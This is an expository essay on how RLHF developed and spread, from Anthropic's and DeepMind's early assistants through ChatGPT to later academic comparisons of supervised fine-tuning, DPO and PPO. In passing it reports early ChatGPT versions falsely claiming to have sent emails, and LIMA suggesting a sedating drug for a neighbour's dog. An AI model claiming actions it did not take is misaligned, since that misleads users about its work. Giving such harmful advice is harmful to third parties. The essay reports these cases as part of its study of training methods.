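Two other laboratories published work on similar systems before ChatGPT appeared. In December 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed using a general language assistant as a test case for alignment research, and studied some simple baseline methods. In April 2022 Bai, Jones and colleagues described Anthropic's full RLHF assistant, a model with 52 billion parameters, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

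Anthropic's workers held conversations with the model and chose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, so that the reward model would learn to penalise it. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, and reward models trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. Training on both kinds solved much of this problem.

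Unlike OpenAI with InstructGPT, Anthropic skipped fine-tuning on human-written answers, trained reward models as large as the policy, and updated the reward models and policy about once a week with fresh comparisons. OpenAI had struggled to collect labels during training in 2019, but Anthropic's weekly updates improved both the data and the model. Workers preferred the final assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, although Bai and colleagues warned against assuming this would hold for real tasks. Anthropic published its helpfulness comparisons.

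Bai and colleagues also found that the alignment tax depended on model size. Their small models lost accuracy on benchmarks after RLHF, while models of 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher when the prompt contained no examples and about the same when it did. Bai and colleagues cautioned that research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions. Academics could usually afford to train only small models, so they might have seen more of the lost accuracy than of the method's benefits.

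DeepMind had published its own system a month earlier. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, described GopherCite, which answered questions from Google search results and supported each answer with an exact quotation. It started from Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter base model. To get example answers without paying people to write them, the team gave Gopher a few examples in its prompt, had it write tens of thousands of answers, and kept about 5,000 that raters approved. The researchers took training data only from raters who agreed with their preferences at least 85% of the time.

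Raters judged GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported by the quotation for 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that needed an explanation. When the system declined to answer the third of questions with the lowest reward model scores, these figures rose to 90% and 80%. But Menick and colleagues showed with TruthfulQA that a quotation can support a false claim, so a rater who checks only the quotation may approve a wrong answer.

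DeepMind's next system, Sparrow, was a chatbot that could write a Google search query and use a passage from the results in its reply. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* described it in September 2022. According to Bai and colleagues, Google's chatbot LaMDA instead relied on supervised learning from ratings of single answers, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. RLHF was therefore not yet the standard way to build a chatbot, even at large companies.

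The teams that did use it had close links to OpenAI. The 31 authors on Anthropic's April paper included Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Askell, who had co-written OpenAI papers on RLHF, and Ben Mann and Jared Kaplan, who had given OpenAI feedback on the InstructGPT paper. But most of the 31, including the first author, Yuntao Bai, had not written any of OpenAI's RLHF papers, so Anthropic had by then spread the skill to other people.

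DeepMind was more a partner of OpenAI than a follower, since its researchers had co-written the 2017 and 2018 studies on games. Its language work was also linked to OpenAI's through Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 paper and was one of GopherCite's 11 authors. Menick and colleagues took their method from the papers of 2017, 2019 and 2020. DeepMind had two RLHF systems before ChatGPT, although a critic of Christiano's retrospective thought that Anthropic was the only company besides OpenAI to have one.

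All of this work came before ChatGPT became famous, so ChatGPT's fame cannot explain it. The published results may have helped persuade these laboratories to adopt the method. But both also had large base models and staff who had already worked on the method, so their example is weak evidence of how much the results alone could help a group that had neither.

### From two branches to ChatGPT

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led the development of PPO, joined the work on human feedback after GPT-3. In an interview with Manke, a writer at the University of California, Berkeley, he credited OpenAI's safety team with starting the work and said he decided to "jump on the bandwagon" when he saw its potential. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how ChatGPT came about, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*.

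According to Schulman, OpenAI had two lines of work. The main one was the instruction-following models, which the company was selling. The other was chat, which grew out of WebGPT, a project Schulman had worked on. The team decided that WebGPT's successor should hold a conversation, because people usually have follow-up questions and their questions sometimes need clarification. They built it on GPT-3.5, a newer base model that finished training in early 2022. They kept web browsing at first but later gave it less emphasis because the model already contained so much knowledge.

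Chat was easier to label than instruction following. Contractors working on the instruction models had to decide what it meant to complete a text helpfully, which confused them and, Schulman thought, the model too. With chat, most people already had an idea of how a helpful robot should talk. Small amounts of data could also fix some surprising faults, such as early versions claiming to have sent an email or called a car. Schulman recalled that about 30 examples of the model explaining that it could not do such things were enough, and that the correction also applied to abilities the examples had not covered.

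Staff then largely forgot about the chat project for a while. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI first fine-tuned it with the instruction branch's methods. Schulman described the results as sometimes amazing and sometimes unhinged, and they were not ready for release. When the team returned to chat, they combined the data from both branches.

OpenAI (2022) described the combined training in its announcement of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into dialogue form and added it to these conversations. For the reward model, it took conversations between contractors and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had contractors rank them. It then trained the policy with PPO and repeated the process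 several times.

The announcement also compared the two models' answers to a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT's answer described him as very excited to be there. ChatGPT's answer pointed out that he had died in 1506, then described what might have surprised him. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT could still give wrong answers that sounded right, partly because reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check them against. ChatGPT was also too wordy, which OpenAI attributed to contractors who preferred longer answers and to over-optimization of the reward model.

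### The release

Few people at OpenAI expected much of ChatGPT. Schulman told Manke that 30 or 40 friends and relatives of the staff had tested it and liked it, but that nobody raved about it. Colleagues who knew about GPT-4 were not excited by a chatbot based on a weaker model. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) gives a similar account from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Testers did not know what to talk to the chatbot about, so the company tried to build specialist chatbots for professionals. It lacked suitable data for these and decided, almost as a last resort, to let the public try the general one.

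OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" to collect feedback and learn about its weaknesses. According to Kahn, more than a million people used it within five days, while Facebook had taken 10 months to reach that number. Google reportedly declared an internal "code red". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the following January that he would have expected about a tenth of the excitement.

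These numbers are weak evidence of how well RLHF works. Compared with the InstructGPT models of January, ChatGPT had a newer base model, conversational training data and a free web page that anyone could use. OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effects of these changes. Schulman attributed the success mainly to ease of use, and also to somewhat fewer invented facts and to users learning from one another. He told Patel that the instruction model OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning and released just before ChatGPT would have come fairly close to ChatGPT if someone had given it a chat interface. He thought an outsider able to fine-tune GPT-3.5 might also have come close without reinforcement learning, by training it over several rounds on answers that people had corrected.

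When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" but gave no figures, so researchers who had read the InstructGPT paper learned little about whether the method worked. OpenAI did name RLHF in the first sentence of its methods description, followed by a diagram of the three steps, so people who wanted to know how ChatGPT worked now came across the technique straight away.

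## How large the academic wave was and when it came

A small number of academics had been training software on human judgements for more than a decade before OpenAI took up the idea. By mid-2024, RLHF featured in about a quarter of the reinforcement learning papers that people were recommending to one another online. The growth in between is hard to date because there seems to be no good published count of RLHF papers over time for 2022 and early 2023, around ChatGPT's release. Existing counts start later, stop too soon or cover a much wider subject.

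### Academic work before 2022

The simplest approach was to let a person reward a program directly. In TAMER, a method from 2009, a person watches a program act and signals approval or disapproval. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, TAMER treats each signal as an estimate of the action's long-term value, so the program can choose the action it expects the person to rate highest. COACH, from 2017, treats the signal as relative to the program's current behaviour. This allows for changes in how a trainer responds, since a trainer may praise a robot's first clumsy steps and stop praising the same steps once the robot usually walks better.

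In preference-based reinforcement learning, programs learned instead from a person's choices between two behaviours, or between two actions in the same situation. Riad Akrour and colleagues introduced it in 2011, and a team that included Johannes Fürnkranz did so independently the same year. Some methods adjusted the policy directly from the comparisons, without a reward model, but researchers hardly used that approach again until they began fine-tuning language models. Christian Wirth, Akrour, Fürnkranz and a colleague surveyed the area in 2017. In their own survey six years later, Kaufmann and colleagues named Wirth's as the last comparable one.

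Research on language developed separately. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, found 22 papers from 2014 to 2019 on training older kinds of language system with human preferences, fewer than four a year. Most were about machine translation or dialogue. Their aims were modest, such as preserving an author's personality in translation or helping people shop online, and none aimed to align a system with human values.

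Few of the 22 papers used direct feedback from people. Collecting it was slow and expensive, so researchers looked for substitutes. Some scored a program's translation by its similarity to an existing human translation of a TED talk or a European Parliament speech, and treated the score as if a person had given it. Others took the length or mood of a user's replies as a sign of satisfaction. Carolin Lawrence and Stefan Riezler compared types of feedback and found numerical ratings more useful than pairwise comparisons, the opposite of OpenAI's experience.

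Cost therefore helped keep the work small, which is consistent with the access view, but it may not have been the main obstacle. Most of the 22 papers used LSTMs or similar networks, and OpenAI's own attempt to apply RLHF to an LSTM in 2017 was unpromising even though OpenAI could afford labelers. Human feedback may have had little to improve until better language models existed. The researchers were also scattered across robotics, translation and dialogue, where they used different names for similar ideas.

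### Counts of papers on human feedback

Kirk and colleagues found another 50 papers that used human feedback to train large language models, which they date from about 2018. Going by the dates in their references, 1 of these papers came out in 2018, 5 in 2019, 6 in 2020, 12 in 2021 and 23 in 2022. Three more appeared before their search ended on 17 February 2023. The number roughly doubled in both 2021 and 2022, and most of the 2022 papers came out before ChatGPT. This is some of the best evidence that growth began before ChatGPT made the subject famous.

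The sample of 50 papers is not evidence of a large academic movement. At least a dozen of the papers came from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and several others came from Google and Meta. Besides RLHF, the sample includes other kinds of training on human feedback, such as fine-tuning on examples that people wrote. The search ended 11 weeks after ChatGPT's release, too soon to find most of the research that ChatGPT might have prompted.

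A reading list on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, the *‘preference learning’ directory*, has a similar pattern. It has about 15 items dated 2021, 24 dated 2022 and 41 dated 2023. The list is at best a rough guide, because one person chose the items, at least six of those from 2023 are news stories, and it misdates Wirth's survey to 2021.

Monthly data are available only from May 2023. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,388 papers that users of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, picked out as notable between May 2023 and April 2026. An AI model gave each paper topics and keywords. In mid-2024, about 25% of the papers on reinforcement learning had RLHF as a keyword. That share fell in 2025 as researchers turned to rewards that a program can check.

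This series does not cover the take-off, and its sample is far from typical. Users picked only 2 to 3% of the papers on the preprint server arXiv, and they probably favoured fashionable subjects. Reinforcement learning accounted for only 9.5% of the sampled papers over the whole period and rose most in 2025, so the quarter of its papers that had the RLHF keyword in mid-2024 probably made up no more than 2.4% of the sample at that time. RLHF papers that Du and colleagues filed under other topics, such as language models, would add to that.

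Conference papers are a less selective sample. For *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), Xue, Zhang and colleagues collected 104,482 papers from 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used software to group them into 324 topics by similarity. One topic, preference alignment, passed 200 papers a year by 2025. That was about 1% of the 18,145 papers collected for 2025, an incomplete year, but between three and four times the average of 56 papers per topic.

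Yearly citation counts for the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues would be another way to date the growth, but none of these studies reports them. The counts could also overstate the amount of research on RLHF, because once the method was well known, authors could cite the paper as background without studying the method themselves.

### Growth compared with what?

The number of AI papers of every kind was rising quickly, so a rise in RLHF papers may mean very little. The table shows a hypothetical field in which the number of papers on one method grows tenfold.

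| | First year | Last year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on the method | 20 | 200 | 10 times as many |
| All AI papers | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 times as many |
| Language-model papers | 100 | 2,000 | 20 times as many |
| Method's share of AI papers | 2% | 2% | None |
| Method's share of language-model papers | 20% | 10% | Halved |

Despite the boom in the first row, the method's share of all AI papers was no higher in the last year than in the first, and its share of language-model papers halved. In this case, the growth of AI research as a whole needs explaining, and perhaps also why language-model researchers were losing interest in the method.

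Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Over that period, the number of reinforcement learning papers per year rose nearly ninefold, from 138 to 1,202. But the total number of papers per year rose from 2,445 to 19,800, so reinforcement learning's share grew only from 5.6% to 6.1%. RLHF could still have replaced older topics within reinforcement learning. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that RLHF and related work helped speed up the growth of reinforcement learning in 2024 and 2025, but they did not count RLHF papers separately.

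In the same study, the share of papers with "language model" among their keywords did rise, from less than 4% in 2022 to 19% in 2025. These papers numbered fewer than 340 a year until 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025.

*Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covered 77 computer science conferences and used a broader definition, counting papers about large language models. An AI model classified each paper from its title and abstract. The study's yearly totals can serve as a baseline for the human-feedback papers that Kirk and colleagues found.

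| Year | Human-feedback papers (Kirk and colleagues) | Language-model papers (Xia and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 | 503 |
| 2020 | 6 | 1,105 |
| 2021 | 12 | 1,595 |
| 2022 | 23 | 2,027 |
| 2023 | 3, up to 17 February | 3,854 |
| 2024 | Not covered | 7,109 |

How much faster the number of human-feedback papers grew than the number of language-model papers depends on the starting year, because the counts are small. From 2019 to 2022, human-feedback papers grew 4.6-fold and language-model papers fourfold, so the ratio between them barely changed. From 2020 to 2022, they grew 3.8-fold and 1.8-fold, so the ratio roughly doubled.

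After 2022, the number of language-model papers rose much faster, growing another 3.5-fold in two years. RLHF papers would have needed to grow by more than that to increase their share. They may well have done so, but no published series can confirm it.

A falling share can also mislead, because the number of papers may not have fallen. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study that includes safety papers from 2020 to 2025, found that research on alignment training, attacks on models and safeguards grew as companies released chat models. Over the same period, agent foundations, the most theoretical kind of safety research, fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%. That drop could have happened without RLHF driving anyone out of theory. The percentages for 2020 fit a total as small as 34 papers, 6 of them on agent foundations. If the total then grew to 1,000 papers, the same number on agent foundations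 would make up 0.6%.

The raw number of RLHF papers is enough for studying why academics wrote more of them than before, but studying why they chose RLHF over other language-model topics requires its share of language-model research. ChatGPT's fame could explain the growth in RLHF papers without explaining that choice, because it drew attention to language models in general.

A smaller problem is that yearly conference totals can't separate the effects of events that happened a few months apart. ICLR is one of the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied, and papers for its 2023 meeting were due in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. An increase at that meeting could not have been a response to ChatGPT.

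### How changing names distort the counts

The number of papers containing the term RLHF would rise from almost nothing in 2021 regardless of how much research academics were doing, because the term was new. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to papers by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2021 and 2022. Later researchers often cite a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as the founding paper of RLHF, but that paper called its method preference-based reinforcement learning. A search for "RLHF" could miss it and most of the earlier work by Akrour, Fürnkranz and Wirth.

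Later changes in vocabulary have the opposite effect. Researchers who use DPO, which involves no reinforcement learning, may describe their work as preference optimization, alignment or post-training. The number of papers that mention RLHF might therefore fall because names or methods changed, even as research on human preferences continued to grow.

Searching for broader terms brings in unrelated papers. In machine translation, for example, "alignment" can mean matching the words of a sentence to those of its translation. Kirk and colleagues searched for titles containing at least two words from a list that included "alignment", "human", "feedback" and "preferences". They got 175 papers after removing duplicates, but only 57 were relevant. They found another 38 by following references, so the search had missed 40% of the 95 papers they used.

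Even within one dataset, the number of papers depends heavily on which labels are included. Khanbayov and Kurban count about 595 papers for 2025 under the single label "reinforcement learning", but 1,202 when they add narrower labels such as offline and multi-agent reinforcement learning. This twofold difference is as large as the yearly growth that Kirk's sample suggests for 2022.

### Who wrote the papers

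None of these studies separates RLHF papers by university and company. The closest, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), covers AI safety and reliability in general. It compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. Between January 2020 and March 2025, the universities had 795 papers on safety and reliability and the companies had 383. These counts include papers on alignment training, but also on subjects such as testing and bias.

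The comparison is difficult because many papers have authors from several institutions. If one university address is enough to make a paper academic, a paper by nine company employees and one university student counts in full. In most of their analysis, Strauss and colleagues instead divided each paper among its authors' institutions, so the university would receive a tenth of this one. They found surprisingly few papers written jointly by company and university researchers. However, they assigned each author to only one institution, so a professor who also worked for a company would not have shown up as a link between the two groups.

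On this measure, the universities produced 3,578 papers on generative AI of all kinds and the companies produced 1,527, but the companies' papers had more citations, about 120,000 against 79,000. The true citation gap was larger, because the data include the InstructGPT paper only as a blog post with no citations. The paper's roughly 13,000 citations would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters.

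Most papers on preference alignment must have come from outside the companies that developed RLHF for language models. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found only 80 papers relevant to safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, across nine approaches. By 2025, conferences were publishing more than 200 papers a year on preference alignment alone. The two counts use different dates and definitions, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain.

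Universities probably supplied many of them. Xia and colleagues ranked institutions by the number of language-model papers they published. Google came first or second every year from 2019 to 2023, and Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were also among the early leaders. By 2024, Tsinghua University, Zhejiang University, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology had moved to the top. All four are outside the United States, so Strauss and colleagues' comparison excludes them.

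Many of the researchers were new to the subject. Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, in *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, examined 16,979 arXiv papers and found that half of all first authors in 2023 were newcomers from parts of computer science outside language research. The number of established RLHF specialists would therefore be a poor measure of the wave's size. A large part of explaining the wave is explaining why people who had been working on something else changed direction.

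### In what sense RLHF was dominant

RLHF remained a small part of AI research. Preference alignment made up about 1% of the conference papers that Xue and colleagues collected for 2025. If there were close to 200 preference-alignment papers, they equaled about 5% of the number of language-model papers that Khanbayov and Kurban found that year, although the two studies used different conferences and definitions. RLHF was also a minority topic within reinforcement learning, where three-quarters of the popular papers in mid-2024 did not have it as a keyword.

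Preference alignment was one of the larger of the 324 topics in Xue's data, though AI research is so divided that no narrow topic could have a majority of papers. Paper counts also leave out researchers who used models trained with RLHF without studying the method. Someone who tested ChatGPT's medical knowledge in 2023, for example, was using a model that OpenAI had trained with RLHF, even if the paper never mentioned it.

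RLHF can therefore fairly be called dominant by 2024 in the sense that it was the best-known way to train a language model on human preferences, and the one against which researchers compared alternatives such as DPO. Most academics in AI, including most of those studying language models, were not working on it.

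## The case that academics followed demonstrated results

The simplest explanation for the growth in RLHF papers is that researchers adopt methods that work. Before 2022, the published successes were in games, simulated robots, writing style, short summaries and answering questions with a web browser. OpenAI then applied the method to almost anything its customers asked for, and labelers preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times as large. Making a language model larger had been the most dependable way to improve it, but RLHF now seemed to improve models more for users at a small fraction of the cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook from 2026, still cites the InstructGPT result and the 2020 summarization study when it introduces the method.

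### Earlier successes on narrow tasks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback produced good results well before 2022, but they attracted few academics. If good results were enough to attract them, the growth in academic research should have started with the backflipping robot of 2017 or the summaries of 2020.

A supporter of the results view can answer that those tasks were narrow. A dialogue researcher in 2020 knew the method worked for very short summaries of Reddit posts, which a labeler could check against the original. In an open conversation, the labeler has no original to check against, and the next request may be for a poem or code. It was far from obvious that one reward model could learn to score all of these, and InstructGPT was strong evidence that it could.

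Model size may also have mattered. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano wrote that most follow-up work to RLHF had not worked well with models at GPT-3's level and seemed to have started working after that. He had expected Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, to be enough for interesting results from debate and from methods that split a hard question into easier ones, but he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. An academic who tried to extend RLHF in this way in 2020 or 2021 would probably have had little to publish.

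The need for very large models explains the lack of extensions better than the lack of applications. Christiano described disappointments with more ambitious methods, while plain RLHF already worked on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. A group could have tried it on translation or dialogue without waiting for a larger model. That need also supports the access view at least as well as the results view, since few academics had such a model to train.

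### What ChatGPT's success was evidence of

InstructGPT's win over the larger GPT-3 was weaker evidence for RLHF than it looks, because InstructGPT had gone through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, while GPT-3 had gone through neither. OpenAI did test the steps separately in the InstructGPT paper. Its labelers preferred models with only supervised fine-tuning to GPT-3, and preferred models that had also gone through reinforcement learning to both, but no outsider could repeat the test.

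ChatGPT combined RLHF with changes to the base model, the training data and the interface. Commenters on Christiano's January 2023 post argued at length about which of these mattered. Christiano had written that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation worked nearly as well and cruder techniques could fix many of the obvious problems. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, and that RLHF deserved at least half the credit.

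Christiano replied that other differences mattered much more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with its users, whereas the earlier models were for software developers. It had also made ChatGPT very easy to try. Most people had not noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was. Christiano thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had used supervised learning on good dialogues instead. He also said Habryka was wrong that RLHF was nearly the only change, because there were large improvements between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the base model for ChatGPT.

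Habryka's better argument about control was that a reward model lets a company train for anything people can recognise, including the avoidance of offensive or controversial statements, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. He thought it would have been much more painful to write enough good dialogues to teach the same thing by imitation. Christiano answered that OpenAI had probably written such dialogues anyway, and its announcement of ChatGPT confirms that it had. He thought written examples gave finer control than rewards, although supervised fine-tuning produced a worse model. He also thought earlier chatbots had failed because their base models were far weaker.

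Habryka and Christiano eventually nearly agreed about ChatGPT's effect on investment. Habryka counted up to $500 billion a year as AI spending, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2 to 5% to a total that large. They disagreed about how much of that effect to credit to RLHF.

The closest thing to an experiment was a comparison of two models on OpenAI's API, both built on GPT-3.5. OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated answers and trained text-davinci-003 with PPO. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. A commenter who had used the models most days for a year thought the big improvement had come earlier, between the GPT-3 base model and text-davinci-002. Another, who had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 with poor results, found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on the day it was released. Others pointed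 out that OpenAI might have changed more than the last training step, so the comparison was inconclusive.

Habryka later added the case of Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which became notorious in February 2023 for hostile replies. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, RLHF made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply done the training badly, because Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, which hadn't gone through RLHF, did not.

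One suggestion in the thread would partly reconcile the two sides. Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF might produce good answers at similar rates but differ more in how often they produce terrible ones. Benchmark scores are averages, so they could easily hide this difference, but a company worried about its reputation would care a great deal about it. The person who suggested this admitted it was a guess, and nobody in the thread had data to test it.

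Schulman's view falls between Christiano's and Habryka's. He thought repeated supervised fine-tuning could have come close to ChatGPT, but told Patel that one round on human-written answers would not have been enough. However good those answers are, a model may be unable to produce anything quite like them, so it fits them poorly. Repeated training on corrected versions of the model's own outputs avoids this, and he said it looks a bit more like reinforcement learning. The training of text-davinci-002 also relied on people's judgements of model outputs, and some commenters counted it as a kind of reinforcement learning. Feedback on the model's own answers, rather than PPO in particular, may therefore have helped most.

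### Whether RLHF would have spread without OpenAI

Habryka also doubted that anyone else would have built an RLHF assistant soon. He argued that no other company focused on capabilities, apart from Anthropic, had set up its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, a gap he put at a year and a half. The gap was about two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

Christiano thought RLHF was bound to happen sooner or later. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success, so Christiano expected Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good without the earlier work. Habryka was not convinced by this example, because he thought Schulman's interest in safety had influenced his choice of project. Schulman's account partly supports Habryka's view, since Schulman credited OpenAI's safety team with starting the work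 he later joined.

Habryka said he would find RLHF teams with no link to Christiano's more convincing evidence. DeepMind's GopherCite and Sparrow only partly qualify, because Geoffrey Irving had brought experience from OpenAI. Meta used RLHF for its Llama 2 chat models, but it released them in July 2023, when AI companies were studying ChatGPT. The best evidence for Christiano's view is that two academic groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, so the idea was not hard to find. Applying it to a large language model took money and engineers, which probably affected when it happened more than whether it happened.

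According to Habryka, who said he might be misremembering, Christiano argued before ChatGPT that if a lack of RLHF were holding back commercial products, more people interested in capabilities would already be working on it. In this argument, a lack of followers is a sign that a result is not very valuable, which is the results view in reverse. The argument is unreliable if researchers are slow to notice good results, and Habryka thought ChatGPT had proved it wrong.

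### The doubts of 2023

Many academics were unsure about RLHF, which counts against the claim that they were following a demonstrated result. Lambert, who built an RLHF team shortly after ChatGPT's release, recalls scepticism in 2023, when "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a common phrase. Small groups had fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model on a limited number of examples and got behaviour much like ChatGPT's. Many companies doubted that they needed RLHF, and the doubt lasted longest among groups that could not afford to collect preference data. *Basics of Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* likewise attributes open research's emphasis on supervised methods partly to the amount of preference data that good RLHF requires.

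Yoav Goldberg, a professor of computer science at Bar-Ilan University, wrote in an online note in April 2023 that the attention to RLHF had puzzled him for a while, because imitating human-written answers seemed sufficient (Goldberg, 2023). An argument about models like ChatGPT changed his mind, not an experiment. When a contractor writes a correct answer containing a fact that the model does not know, imitation trains the model to state things without any basis. With a reward, developers can penalise invented answers and favour admitting ignorance. The argument is plausible, but a leading language researcher still had to work it out for himself five months after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that the published results had not convinced him.

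The best-known experiment on the doubters' side came a month later. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no further training. They took 400 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces from Reddit and 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied questions but a uniform style of answer, so they removed Stack Exchange answers that were too short or written in the first person.

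Zhou and colleagues tested their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough for the later training. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. The table shows how often they judged LIMA's answer at least as good.

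| System | LIMA as good or better |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, RLHF) | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic, feedback from an AI model) | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, RLHF) | 43% |

LIMA also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. Training a smaller LLaMA on up to 16 times as many examples did not raise the scores ChatGPT gave it, but using more varied questions and better answers did. At first, LIMA lost track of the request within three exchanges in 6 of 10 test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 example dialogues to its training data, the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%.

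LIMA showed that a strong base model needs few examples to become a passable assistant. It did not show that RLHF adds nothing, because Zhou and colleagues did not compare it with a version of the same LLaMA model trained with RLHF. The systems in the table had different base models, so LIMA's advantage over text-davinci-003 might have come from LLaMA or from the well-chosen examples. The percentages also include ties, so workers preferred GPT-4's answer outright 57% of the time.

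The paper also reported weaknesses where the commenter under Christiano's post had expected RLHF to help most. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, and it did worse when the harmful purpose was only implied. When asked for something to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended a sedating allergy drug. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial products and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak response.

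Lambert thinks casual readers drew the wrong lesson from LIMA. He argues that a few thousand examples can change a model's style and raise its scores on chat tests, but that these gains do not always carry over to harder tasks. He also argues that Meta would not have trained its own chat models on LIMA's data alone. Lambert has spent years building and promoting RLHF systems, so he is not a neutral judge. Later experiments that held the base model fixed mostly support him, though the gains were moderate.

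### Controlled comparisons from 2024 onwards

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) provided a much cleaner test in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. The team, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, started from one fine-tuned model with 13 billion parameters, built on Llama 2. They trained some versions of it with DPO and others with PPO, using about 61,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which an AI model had judged the answers. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks, grouped by subject. The PPO scores are from the best PPO version, which used a reward model with 70 billion parameters.

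| Subject | Fine-tuning only | With DPO | With PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 55.4 | 55.3 | 55.4 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 50.9 | 53.9 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 45.9 | 47.3 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| Following instructions | 44.2 | 52.8 | 55.8 |
| Average | 56.8 | 61.0 | 62.8 |

Preference training added 4 to 6 points on average, mostly in truthfulness and instruction following. It taught the model almost no new facts, as the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis would predict. But the gain in reasoning is hard to explain as a change in style. The PPO models were much more likely than the DPO models to work through a problem step by step, and Ivison and colleagues suggested that this may explain their better reasoning.

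Human judgements helped far less. Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 datasets, and the best one with human judgements, Anthropic's published comparisons, raised the average score by only 1.3 points. Votes collected in 2024 from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, lowered the average by 5.3 points because the safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. An academic who downloaded human preference data and followed OpenAI's method could easily have concluded that RLHF hardly worked.

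Larger models also gained from preference training. For *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on about 939,000 prompts, over 900 times as many as LIMA had, then applied DPO to comparisons judged by an AI model. DPO raised the average score by 4.1 points at 8 billion parameters, 3.6 points at 70 billion and 2.1 points at 405 billion, although the tests for the largest model differed slightly. Preference training therefore still helped models that had already trained on far more supervised data than the doubters thought necessary.

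Over 40% of the 8-billion-parameter model's average gain across 12 benchmarks came from AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares chat answers. The model's score on that test rose from 12.4 to 33.5. A model trained on an AI model's preferences is likely to score well with an AI judge, so part of the improvement may reflect the judge's preferences rather than better answers. Gains in mathematics are harder to explain this way, and the same model improved from 31.5 to 42.0 on a test of competition problems. However, the largest model got worse on the mathematics test, and safety scores fell at all three model sizes.

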